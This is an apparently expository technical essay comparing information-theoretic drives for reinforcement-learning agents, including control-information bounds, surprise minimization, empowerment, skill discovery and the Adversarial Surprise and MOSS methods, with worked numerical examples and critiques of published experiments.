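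Touchette and Lloyd's first paper summarizes the result as a one-for-one exchange, in which each bit of information removes at most one bit more than blind control could. This summary is easy to misread because B is a maximum over all starting distributions, as their second paper makes explicit. For example, suppose a scrambled 100-bit memory has two buttons, one that clears it and one that does nothing. If either button is equally likely to be the working one, pressing one blind removes 50 bits on average. An agent that knows which button works removes all 100, so one bit of information lets it remove 50 more. The theorem still holds because B is 100, the amount that blindly pressing the left button would remove if that button were always the working one.

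### Walls, resets and closed gates

Some actions remove entropy without any measurement. If the agent has a reset button that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, pressing it removes the whole bit of entropy, and a sensor would not help remove more. Touchette and Lloyd describe such actions as many-to-one, because several starting states lead to the same final state. For example, a floor that slopes towards one corner brings marbles to that corner from wherever they start. A wall that keeps out the wind works slightly differently, because it prevents a disturbance from adding entropy, as Ashby's buffering does.

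The theorem can also be used to test whether a controller uses information about the system's state. If the system's entropy falls by more than B, the controller must have done so. The test is weak when a powerful blind action is available. If one button wipes the whole system, B is as large as any possible fall in entropy, so the test cannot distinguish a careful controller from one that always presses the button.

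A surprise minimizer may need even less information, because SMiRL measures variety within an episode. Suppose a goat wanders among four spots with gates between them, and the agent shuts all the gates at the start of each episode without looking. The goat then stays where it is for the whole episode, so SMiRL's surprise falls towards zero. The goat's position still has 2 bits of entropy across episodes, so by Touchette and Lloyd's measure the agent has removed none. The agent would need to find the goat, or have a many-to-one way of herding it, only if it had to put the goat in the same spot every episode.

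This may help explain why random behaviour beat most of the trained agents in the small TwoRoom environment, where an agent can freeze any particle it happens to come near. Stopping things is strong evidence that an agent affected its environment, but weaker evidence that it knew much about that environment.

### When uncertainty keeps growing

The theorem covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have found analogous limits on physical entropy when a controller measures and acts repeatedly. Repeated control matters in an unstable environment because new uncertainty arises after each correction.

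Touchette and Lloyd study this with the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour:

next x = r·x·(1 − x).

At r = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by an average factor of about 1.5 per step, which adds 0.59 bits. The controller can change r only slightly, and uncertainty grows at every setting it uses. B is therefore negative, and no blind controller can hold x steady. To keep x within a given interval, a controller must gather at least 0.59 bits at every step, which means measuring x to within about two thirds of the interval's width.

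In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a standard method for controlling chaos came close to the theoretical limit when its sensor reported which small interval x was in. It did clearly worse when the sensor added Gaussian noise. In one run, the controller was switched off after 100 steps, and the chaotic motion returned at once. An agent in an environment like this must keep measuring and acting to maintain control, whereas one that can build a wall or freeze an object may be able to stop measuring.

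Similar ideas have been used for much larger systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as reducing uncertainty about a future state, given the sensor readings and the actuators' actions, and applies this to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

### Optimization as compression

A bit that always ends up as 0 has the same entropy as one that always ends up as 1, but most controllers prefer one of these outcomes. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2021) adds a preference by fixing a target model p. An efficient code for p gives short descriptions to states that are probable under p. It describes state x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, which is the surprise of x under p. In this account, optimizing the world means moving it into states with short descriptions.

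This is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. If one defines utility as active inference does,

u(x) = log p(x),

then the policy with the lowest expected surprise has the highest expected utility. The reverse also works. Given any utility function over a finite set of states, one can set p(x) in proportion to 2^u(x), so that each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. For example, suppose a pile of lumber has utility 0, a half-built house 1 and a finished house 2. The corresponding probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the surprises are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits.

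Expected surprise again equals H(d) + KL(d‖p), where d is now the distribution of states the agent brings about. Wentworth interprets minimizing the first term as making the world more predictable and minimizing the second as making it resemble the model. The agent minimizes the sum by always producing the model's most probable state, so it tries to match the model as a whole only if the entropy H(d) is fixed. For example, an agent that always finishes the house has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits, while one that reproduces the model's proportions exactly, leaving lumber lying around one time in seven, has 1.38 bits. Wentworth shows how to hold H(d) fixed by adding variables to the description, which the target model then ignores.

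With a fixed target, one bit of information can also reduce expected surprise by more than one bit. Suppose a bit starts out random and the target model gives 0 a probability of 0.999. A blind agent's expected surprise is about 5 bits, and an agent with a perfect sensor brings it almost to zero. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem has no useful counterpart here. Expected surprise is an average over starting states, so no controller can reduce it by more than the best action does from the most favourable start. In this example, that start is a bit known to be 1, and flipping it without sensing it reduces surprise by about 10 bits. A bound based on the best blind result from any start therefore doesn't depend on how much the controller knows.

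### Does the number of bits measure anything useful?

Commenters on Wentworth's post questioned whether compression captures what people mean by optimization. One of them, localdeity, imagined a world with 100 bits of possible states and someone who likes a random three quarters of them. Satisfying this person only reduces the possibilities to 99.58 bits, even if the difference in utility between the liked states and the rest is enormous. Wentworth replied that the reduction should be small, because the target is large and easy to hit.

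Localdeity's second example is harder to answer. Ten heavy rocks have to go into a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants them to fill the bottom row and another wants them to fill the top row. Both goals narrow the possible arrangements by the same amount, but the second takes much more lifting. Wentworth answered that energy used for lifting can't be used to optimize something else, so a full account would include it. This is reasonable, but the count then has to cover everything else the energy could have done. The number of bits removed from one part of the world, considered alone, is a poor guide to effort.

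"Compression" is also misleading if it suggests tidiness. Another commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many holes as possible, which takes more detail to describe than a smooth one. Wentworth answered that one could use a model that gives smooth walls longer codes than walls with holes. The theory can represent any goal, so it rules out none, and critics made a similar complaint about free-energy accounts of the dark room. The identity shows that expected surprise under a fixed model can express a goal, but whoever chooses the model has to supply that goal.

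### A target that moves with the agent

SMiRL has no such fixed target, so surprise can also fall because the model has adapted to the world. Active inference usually excludes this because, as Kiefer explains, it treats the probability of observations as fixed while the agent is choosing what to do, and the agent acts to produce evidence for the model it has.

For example, suppose an object has been in position A for 100 steps when something knocks it into position B. A model that starts with one imaginary observation of each position gives B a probability of 1/102, or 6.7 bits of surprise. If the model stays fixed, every further step in B adds another 6.7 bits, so the agent always has a reason to put the object back. If the model keeps learning, each position has 1 bit of surprise after 100 steps in B, so the agent no longer has that reason.

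A fixed-target agent therefore tries to stay in particular states, while a SMiRL agent tries to stay in whichever states have become familiar to it. One can still describe SMiRL as maximizing a fixed utility function, but only over the augmented states its policy receives, not physical states alone.

### Low entropy without control, and control without low entropy

Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a precondition for control, but say that control involves more. A stone that an agent cannot lift always stays in the same place, so its position has zero entropy, but the agent has no influence over it. Measuring the fall in entropy instead of its final level rules out the stone, but not a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl without help, wherever in the bowl it is released. A better test of what the controller contributed is to compare the result with what would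 have happened anyway, or with the result of the best blind action.

An agent with excellent control can also produce a lot of variety. The patroller from the four-room example has 2 bits of visitation entropy, although its position at each step is certain. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns only the uncertainty at a given step, which is zero here.

Nor does control require low uncertainty at each step. A card dealer who shuffles an ordered deck thoroughly raises its entropy from zero to about 226 bits, and does so on purpose. Touchette and Lloyd themselves mention mixing as a case where a controller should increase entropy instead of reducing it. Four examples show that neither measure tracks control (entropies in bits):

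| | Positions visited in one episode | Position at a given step, over many episodes | Could the agent have made it otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone the agent cannot lift | 0 | 0 | No |
| Agent patrolling four rooms | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Agent that rolls a die, then stays in that room | about 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Goat wandering out of the agent's reach | 2 | 2 | No |

The last column is closer to what control theorists call controllability. In Touchette and Lloyd's version, an agent has perfect control from state x if, for every state it might want next, some action is certain to bring that state about. This requires many reachable states and little noise in the response to each action. The agent doesn't control the unliftable stone, which has only one reachable position, or the goat, whose position doesn't depend on what the agent does. The definition leaves open which state the agent chooses,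 so an agent could use the same control to keep a room still or to rearrange it every day. Empowerment combines variety and reliability into a quantity that an agent can maximize.

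## How does empowerment combine variety with predictability?

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a way to judge how good a situation is without choosing a task. They noticed that much of what organisms seek gives them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, strategy improved once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves a player can make.

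Counting actions is not enough, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel that carries information from its actions to its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways p(a) of choosing actions.

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the sensor reading that follows. If the agent can see everything, S′ is the next state. The mutual information I(A; S′) measures how much information the reading contains about the action. It is zero when the agent has no influence over what it senses.

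Only influence that the agent can perceive counts toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Permanently covering a robot's camera would therefore lower its empowerment, although it would reduce surprise for a surprise minimizer that learns from images.

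### Variety minus noise

Mutual information is the average of a log ratio:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a, s′) log (p(s′|a)/p(s′)).

Splitting the logarithm gives

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

In the difference H(S′) − H(S′|A), the first term is the variety of outcomes, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. Empowerment is therefore high where an agent can produce many different outcomes, each predictable from the action that produces it. The same quantity equals H(A) − H(A|S′), the variety of actions minus the uncertainty that remains about the action once the outcome is known.

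Rearranging the first version shows how empowerment relates to the other two drives:

H(S′) = I(A; S′) + H(S′|A)

total variety = controllable part + noise.

State-entropy maximization rewards the total entropy of future states, surprise minimization penalizes it, and empowerment rewards only the part the agent can control. This comparison concerns a single choice from one starting point, while visitation entropy covers an entire run. The two agree if each action has the same effects no matter how often the agent repeats it.

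Suppose there are three lamps, each with four buttons and four possible colours. On the random lamp, every button produces a random colour. On the selector lamp, each button produces its own colour. The stuck lamp is red whatever the agent presses. The table shows the best each drive can do, in bits:

| | Random lamp | Selector lamp | Stuck lamp | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-entropy maximizer: highest entropy it can reach | 2 | 2 | 0 | Random = selector > stuck |
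| Surprise minimizer: lowest entropy it can reach | 2 | 0 | 0 | Selector = stuck > random |
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 0 | Selector > random = stuck |

A state-entropy maximizer gets 2 bits from the random lamp whichever button it presses, and gets the same from the selector lamp by varying its presses. A surprise minimizer can press one button of the selector lamp forever. Once its model has adapted, the colour is as predictable as the stuck lamp's, so the agent has no reason to prefer either lamp. Only empowerment favours the selector lamp over both of the others, because it measures how much the agent can control the colour.

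A little noise in the selector lamp breaks the surprise minimizer's tie in favour of the stuck lamp. Suppose each button on the selector gives its own colour 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random. Even an agent that always presses the same button then faces 0.63 bits of entropy, so a surprise minimizer would give up its choice of four colours to avoid the noise. Empowerment falls only from 2 bits to 1.37, so an empowerment maximizer would keep the noisy selector. The noise makes no difference to a state-entropy maximizer, which can still get its 2 bits.

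### What an agent could do

Unlike visitation entropy and surprise, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. An agent at the selector lamp has 2 bits of empowerment even if it always presses red. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a later introduction also called *Empowerment*, stress that the action distribution in the formula is not the agent's policy. It is used only to score situations, and the agent then heads for those with high scores.

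*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a mountain, where many trails lead from the top down to different places. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, climbs to the top and stays there. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment, the mutual information its behaviour actually produces, walks down different trails on different occasions. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a key at the end of a hallway opened up extra areas. The agent that sought potential empowerment fetched the key, then waited in the middle of the room. Once settled, such an agent visits very few states, so its visitation entropy would be low, like that of a surprise minimizer.

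Because the formula takes a maximum, a noisy action doesn't lower empowerment if the agent can avoid it. Suppose one button always gives red, another always gives blue, and a third gives either at random. Pressing all three equally often yields 0.67 bits of mutual information between button and color, but empowerment is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by ignoring the third button and pressing the other two equally often.

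Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move in four directions, it can reach 5 cells in one step (2.3 bits) and 13 in two (3.7 bits). From a corner, it can reach only 3 cells in one step (1.6 bits) and 6 in two (2.6 bits). A longer horizon can change which place scores best. When Ji and colleagues joined two rooms by a narrow door, a short horizon gave high scores to both the door and the middle of each room, while a long horizon favoured the door.

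Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a light switch has "up" and "down" positions, and half the time someone has reversed the wiring. An agent that can't tell which wiring it faces has zero empowerment over the light, because "up" is equally likely to turn it on or off. If the agent knows the wiring, it has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general result that an agent's average empowerment never falls when it learns more about its situation.

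### When more bits are less useful

Empowerment counts every controllable bit equally, whether or not it matters to anyone, so a panel of 20 switches for decorative lights offers 20 bits while a door lock offers one. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) warn about this problem in AI assistants. They construct cases in which an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment chooses an interface with huge influence over irrelevant details, even though another interface would let the person achieve every goal they might have.

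Empowerment is only loosely linked to usefulness, even when every outcome is equally likely to matter. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, an agent with high empowerment has skills that earn at least a certain average reward on random new tasks. But this is only a lower bound, and a situation with more empowerment can be worse for new tasks. Suppose an agent can reach either of two places with certainty, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. In a second situation, it can aim for any of three places but ends up in each of the two wrong ones 10% of the time, which gives 0.66 bits. If each place has a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an agent that aims for the best place earns 0.56 on average in the first situation and 0.59 in the second, because the third option more than makes up for the lower reliability. In worlds with continuous states, the link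 can fail altogether, because an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all end in almost the same place and earn almost the same reward.

### Skill discovery as approximate empowerment

Exact empowerment soon becomes expensive to compute. With five actions, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. Skill-discovery methods avoid this by giving the policy an extra input, z, which the program draws at random and holds fixed for a whole episode. A skill is the behaviour that results from one value of z. Training then raises the mutual information between skills and states, which *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) writes in two forms:

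I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) (reverse form)

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) (forward form).

DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*, uses the reverse form. It draws skills uniformly, which fixes H(Z) at its maximum. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses which skill is running. The agent's reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill. With four skills, the reward is 1.85 bits when the discriminator is 90% sure of the right one, and zero when it can only guess. Both networks gain when skills become easier to tell apart, so they cooperate instead of competing. On average the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information when the discriminator is perfect.

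Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their objective as maximizing the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills.

However, the definition of empowerment takes a maximum over how often the agent chooses each action, and DIAYN fixes those frequencies. An earlier method that learned them soon used only a handful of skills, because it practised its most distinctive skills most often and the others never improved. Ji and colleagues show that choosing skills uniformly loses nothing in principle, since several values of z can map to the same behaviour. The more important difference is that DIAYN trains effective empowerment,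 usually from one fixed starting state. It teaches the hiker to walk down the trails but does not reward climbing to where they begin.

Mutual information also gives an agent little reason to explore. Suppose an agent has two skills on a grid of 16 cells. If each skill roams over its own half of the grid, H(S) is 4 bits and H(S|Z) is 3. If each skill stays in its own single cell, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S|Z) is zero. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. DIAYN favours roaming only because it adds a bonus for random actions. The equal scores help explain why *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that methods based on mutual information tend to revisit known states, and why *COLLIE* (2026) warns of static behaviours. *COLLIE* lists adding a reward for state entropy as one remedy.

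The forward form makes the balance between variety and predictability explicit. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, train an agent on

H(s′|s) − H(s′|s, z).

Their program learns to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward for each step is approximately

log q(s′|s, z) − log p(s′|s).

The first part rewards low surprise under a model that is given the current skill, and the second rewards high surprise under a model that isn't. The agent scores well when a step is typical of its current skill but unusual across its skills as a whole. Random static on a television earns no reward, because knowing the skill doesn't help to predict it. Predictable skills are also easier to plan with. Given a task, Sharma and colleagues could choose a sequence of skills by simulating the results, with no further training. This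 worked much better than planning over single actions with a standard learned model.

Another approach separates the agent from its surroundings. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, reward a robot for mutual information between its own state, such as its gripper's position, and the state of a nearby object. Their method, MUSIC, is not the empowerment method in Rhinehart and colleagues' comparison. *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes a closely related method, splits the mutual information into two terms, which reward the robot for making the object's position varied overall but predictable from the robot's own position. MUSIC estimates the mutual information by training a network to give high scores to pairs of gripper and object positions from the same moment and low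 scores to pairs shuffled between moments.

The robot learned to pick up a cube without any task reward. Its intrinsic reward peaked as it lifted the cube and was close to zero when it held the cube still. Adding MUSIC also helped a robot that received a task reward and a reward for reaching goals, raising its success rate from 21% to 95% in pushing trials and from 4% to 49% in pick-and-place trials.

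These results are good for teaching robots to handle objects, but their link to empowerment is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues prove that their reward equals the mutual information between actions and surroundings if each action corresponds to exactly one gripper position. This condition doesn't hold for their robots, because the same action moves the gripper to different positions from different starting points. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish influence from correlation. If an arm follows a rolling ball without touching it, the arm's position is highly informative about the ball's, but the arm has no control over the ball. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is calculated as if the agent chose its actions freely, without reacting to the ball.

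### Are empowerment and active inference nearly the same?

Kiefer sees empowerment, active inference and the maximum occupancy principle as three versions of constrained entropy maximization, in which an agent seeks variety within some limit. For empowerment, the limit is that outcomes must stay predictable from actions. For active inference, it is the agent's preferences about what it will observe. Maximum occupancy, the proposal of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, has no explicit limit. At each step it rewards

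α·H(A|s) + β·H(S′|s, a),

the randomness of the agent's actions plus the randomness of what follows, with adjustable weights α and β.

Kiefer argues that maximum-occupancy agents avoid death only because their designer has implicitly divided the world into an agent that acts and an environment that does not. In the simulations, death is a state where nothing varies any more, but a real body decays after death, and the added entropy ought to attract such an agent. This is a fair point when β is positive, because randomness in the environment then counts as reward. It has less force when β is zero, the default in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, because a dead agent takes no actions and so gets no reward, however much its surroundings vary. Any reward for actions still has to assume the division between agent and environment.

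Kiefer also makes the stronger claim that maximizing empowerment is closely related to minimizing expected free energy. An agent without preferences maximizes expected information gain, which is the mutual information between hidden states and observations. Kiefer reasons that because the agent chooses its states by choosing its actions, it in effect also maximizes the mutual information between actions and observations.

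The three lamps show that this step fails. Suppose the state is the lamp's colour, which the agent sees clearly, and the agent knows how each lamp works. Pressing a button on the random lamp gives the agent 2 bits of information about the colour. Pressing a chosen button on the selector lamp gives it none, because it already knows which colour will appear. An active-inference agent without preferences would therefore choose the random lamp, for which empowerment is zero.

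Kiefer's derivation in the preprint contains a separate error. It writes the mutual information between policies π and observations o as H(π) − H(o|π), which combines the first term of one correct formula with the second term of another. This gives the stuck lamp 2 bits, because the agent has four buttons to choose from and always knows what will happen. Maximum occupancy with a negative β, which Kiefer describes as an approximation to empowerment, has the same problem. The table gives each quantity in bits, with α set to 1:

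| | Random lamp | Selector lamp | Stuck lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Information gain about the colour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kiefer's formula, or maximum occupancy with β = −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy with β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy with β = 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Kiefer also cites *Sophisticated Inference*, which describes empowerment as a special case of active inference in which all policies are equally risky, meaning their predicted outcomes are equally far from the preferred ones. The agent then maximizes the entropy of its policies minus the ambiguity of its observations. Ambiguity is zero when the agent sees a lamp's colour clearly, so all three lamps score 2 bits.

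The three theories can therefore reasonably be described as constrained entropy maximization, but they can recommend opposite choices. Kiefer's formula matches empowerment when outcomes are as varied as actions, as with the random and selector lamps. It fails when many actions lead to the same result, and that case led Klyubin and colleagues to measure a channel's capacity instead of counting actions.

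## What happens when novelty seeking and surprise minimization compete or alternate?

Empowerment combines variety and predictability in one score. Another approach is to train two policies for one agent, one to seek surprise and the other to avoid it. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) made these policies compete in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*. They wanted behaviour like that of a child in a playroom who stacks and combines the toys, rather than scattering them in every possible pattern or putting them straight back in the box.

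### Two policies in one body

Adversarial Surprise has an Explore policy and a Control policy, which take turns choosing the agent's actions:

1. Explore acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. Control takes over wherever Explore has left the agent. At each step it receives SMiRL's reward applied to observations, log p_θ(o), under a model that starts afresh each episode.
3. When Control's turn ends, the program adds up Control's rewards and gives Explore the negative of the total.
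4. Explore begins its next turn wherever Control has left the agent.

The objective is

max over π_E, min over π_C of −E[Σ log p_θ(o_t)],

where π_E and π_C are the two policies and the sum covers Control's turn. Explore earns nothing for surprise during its own turn. Leaving the agent in front of flashing lights pays only if Control cannot get away from them.

In practice, the program counts surprise only in the second half of Control's turn, so Control can pass through surprising states on the way to a calmer place. Suppose Control has 32 steps, a room with flashing lights brings 3 nats of surprise per step, and a quiet room brings almost none. If Control can reach the quiet room within 10 steps, Explore earns almost nothing by leaving the agent among the lights. If Explore leaves the agent in a far corner and Control needs 24 steps to get out, steps 17 to 24 count and Explore earns about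 24 nats. Once Control learns a faster way out, Explore has to find a harder situation.

Fickinger and colleagues state that Explore can affect Control's surprise only through the state it leaves the agent in. However, their pseudocode also adds observations from Explore's turns to the model's history, so Explore could influence what counts as familiar. For instance, it could stay out of a room until the end of its turn so that the room is still new when Control takes over.

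### Why noise attracts an entropy seeker

Fickinger and colleagues analyse the game in a block MDP. In this kind of environment, one state can produce many different observations, but no two states can produce the same one. Four rooms with walls of different colours would qualify, because any picture identifies the room even if the lights in it flash at random. Observation entropy then splits exactly into state entropy and sensor noise:

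H(O) = H(S) + Σ d(s) h(s).

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and h(s) is the entropy of the observations it receives there. To find the shares that maximize H(O), let Z be the sum of e^h(s) over all states, and let d\*(s) = e^h(s)/Z. Since h(s) = log d\*(s) + log Z,

H(O) = Σ d(s) [h(s) − log d(s)] = log Z − KL(d‖d\*).

The divergence is zero only when d equals d\*, so the best share of time to spend in each state is proportional to e raised to the power of that state's noise.

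Suppose an agent that maximizes observation entropy can divide its time as it likes among four rooms, one with 3 nats of noise and three that are silent. Three nats correspond to about 20 equally likely pictures (e³ ≈ 20.1), while each silent room has only one. The agent tries to see all 23 pictures equally often, so it spends 20.1/23.1, or 87%, of its time in the noisy room and 4% in each silent room.

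| Share of time in the noisy room | Observation entropy (nats) | State entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| 87% | 3.14 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

An agent that never leaves the noisy room is only 0.14 nats below the maximum entropy, so it has little incentive to learn the way out. The effect grows quickly with the noise. Ten lights that each show one of two colours at random can produce 1,024 pictures, which raises the best share of time in that room to 99.7%.

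Minimizing H(O) leads to the dark-room problem, since the lowest value comes from staying in a single state with the least noise.

Fickinger and colleagues use the formula to explain why RND, one of the novelty seekers in the SMiRL experiments, gets stuck. The formula describes RND only roughly, because RND rewards prediction errors, which can shrink with practice even if the pictures keep changing.

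Another possible remedy does not need an opponent. Zamboni and colleagues prove that state entropy is at least observation entropy minus the average noise, even when different states can produce the same observation. Subtracting the noise directly would require knowing which states the agent visits, so they instead penalize observations that many different states could have produced, which a designer can identify from the properties of the sensors. They tested this in a grid world where one area gave almost random observations and another gave reliable ones. With the penalty, the agent visited the reliable area more, and its state entropy came closer to that of an agent that could see the true state. The penalty would do little about the flashing lights in the four rooms, however, because every picture there already identifies its room.

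### What does the coverage theorem guarantee?

Fickinger and colleagues also prove that Adversarial Surprise covers the states of a block MDP in a limited sense. They define a dark room as any state whose noise is as low as that of the quietest state. The theorem assumes that from every state, the agent can be certain of reaching some dark room in exactly T steps, the length of Control's turn, and that the way back takes no more than T. The proof goes as follows:

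1. Wherever Explore leaves the agent, Control can end its turn in a dark room, so it does.
2. All dark rooms are equally noisy, so the noise term in H(O) is now constant.
3. Explore can therefore raise H(O) only by making the agent end up in a greater variety of dark rooms.
4. Every state is within T steps of a dark room, so every state is within T steps of one that the agent visits.

This guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent visits every state. Suppose a corridor has 65 cells, the middle one is the only dark room, and T is 32. Every cell is within 32 steps of the middle, so an agent that always ends its turn there satisfies the theorem.

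The agent can easily meet the requirement of exactly T steps if it can wait in the dark room after arriving early. Guaranteeing that it arrives is harder. If each step fails 1% of the time, a 32-step journey has a 72% chance of going without a mistake. Extra time for recovery raises the chance of arriving but never makes it certain. The agent must also be able to reach a dark room from everywhere, which rules out one-way drops and doors that lock behind it.

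The first step of the proof also leaves out an option that Control has. Suppose a building has a silent room at each end and a hall with 0.1 nats of noise in between, and Explore leaves the agent near each end half the time. If Control always goes to the nearest silent room, observation entropy over many turns is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it always goes to the hall, observation entropy is 0.1 nats. Control therefore does better by ending its turns in the hall than in the silent rooms. The theorem's conclusion still holds here because everything is within T steps of the hall, but it does not follow that Explore spreads the agent's visits over all the dark rooms.

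### Experiments in rooms and games

The experimenters tested coverage directly in grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only a small area around itself. In each 128-step episode, Explore and Control each took two 32-step turns. Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms over the course of training, and more rooms per episode than the other methods. The lights distracted RND, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or faced the wall. In Asymmetric Self-Play, one policy acts and a second has to repeat or reverse what it did. In these grid worlds, the first policy could easily produce random results that the second could not reproduce.

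The results support the argument about noise. However, the room counts include both Explore's and Control's turns, so they don't show that Control, the surprise-minimizing policy, explores widely by itself.

During the first 1,000 training steps in the Doom scenario TakeCover, Adversarial Surprise reached every sideways position, while RND missed both edges and SMiRL missed the right edge. These results cover only early training, so they give little evidence of what the agents eventually did.

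The experimenters also measured game scores after training without game reward. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in Doom and in three of four Atari games (Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders). Berzerk had been classed as unsuitable for surprise minimization based on its relative entropy gap, and SMiRL by itself did poorly there. SMiRL scored highest in Freeway, where the player crosses a road and keeping surprise low largely means not being hit by cars.

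These scores are probably somewhat inflated. According to the paper's appendix, the experimenters ran six seeds of each method and compared the best three as a measure of "best-case performance", although the caption to the Atari results gives the number of seeds as five. Selecting the best runs favours methods whose results vary a lot and makes the confidence intervals hard to interpret.

A separate test gave the agent a switch that stopped the lights from changing. RND and Asymmetric Self-Play did not learn to use it. SMiRL and the standard version of Adversarial Surprise used it about equally often, so competition alone did not make the agent more likely to stop the lights. Adversarial Surprise used the switch more than SMiRL only when the program erased the history after each pair of turns instead of after each episode. With a short history, the agent gains little by returning to places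 it saw long ago, so it has more reason to reduce change in its current surroundings.

### Locking the door against a rival

The clearest effect of competition appeared in a world with one noisy room and one dark room, joined by a door whose position changed between episodes. The agent started in the noisy room with the door open. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. The policies learned in three stages:

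1. Control learned to find the door and go into the dark room.
2. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and go to the point farthest from the door, so that Control could not get back before the program started counting surprise.
3. Control learned to use its first turn to enter the dark room and lock the door, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

A SMiRL agent could learn to enter the dark room, but it would have no reason to lock the door because nothing would later take it back to the noisy room. Control benefits from the lock only during its second turn, at least 32 steps later. Control's reward depends only on its own observations, yet it learned to restrict what another policy could do. In this experiment the two policies shared a body, and the environment already contained a door that could lock.

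The second stage also shows how the coverage theorem's assumption can fail, because Explore succeeded by finding places from which Control could not reach a dark room in time.

### One agent with two sets of skills

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the contest with a simple schedule. Their method, MOSS, trains a single policy that has some skills for seeking surprise and others for avoiding it. Adding the two rewards would not work, because if r is the reward for surprise, a weighted sum of r and −r is just a multiple of r, and the agent would only ever seek surprise or only ever avoid it.

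MOSS gives the policy a list of 64 numbers that specifies a skill, and draws a new list every 50 steps. It draws the numbers between 0 and 1 in the first half of each episode, for skills that seek surprise, and between −1 and 0 in the second half, for skills that avoid it.

To measure surprise, the program compares a transition (a pair of consecutive states) with a batch of past transitions and calculates the average distance R to the nearest ones in a learned representation. The reward is log(1 + R) for a seeking skill and −log(1 + R) for an avoiding skill. If the nearest transitions are on average 4 units away, the rewards are +1.61 and −1.61. Familiarity therefore depends on training as a whole, whereas in SMiRL it depends only on the current episode.

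If the program always uses seeking skills, MOSS becomes an earlier method, Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), so CIC is a good baseline for testing whether the avoiding skills help. Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark with three simulated robots and four tasks for each. Agents trained for 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one, with 12 seeds per task. The table averages the four task scores for each robot.

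| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise (better policy) | 579 | 420 | 141 |

Across all tasks, MOSS's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 6% higher than CIC's. Nearly all of the improvement came from the four-legged robot, where RND, a pure novelty seeker, did almost as well as MOSS. Adversarial Surprise did worse than MOSS on all three robots, but these environments lack the random disturbances it was designed for.

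The size of MOSS's lead is also uncertain because CIC's scores vary between papers. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports an average of 583 for CIC with the four-legged robot, instead of 524, which would reduce MOSS's lead there from about 150 points to about 90. Later methods have also improved on CIC. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) reports an interquartile mean of 91% of expert performance for its method, compared with 75% for CIC.

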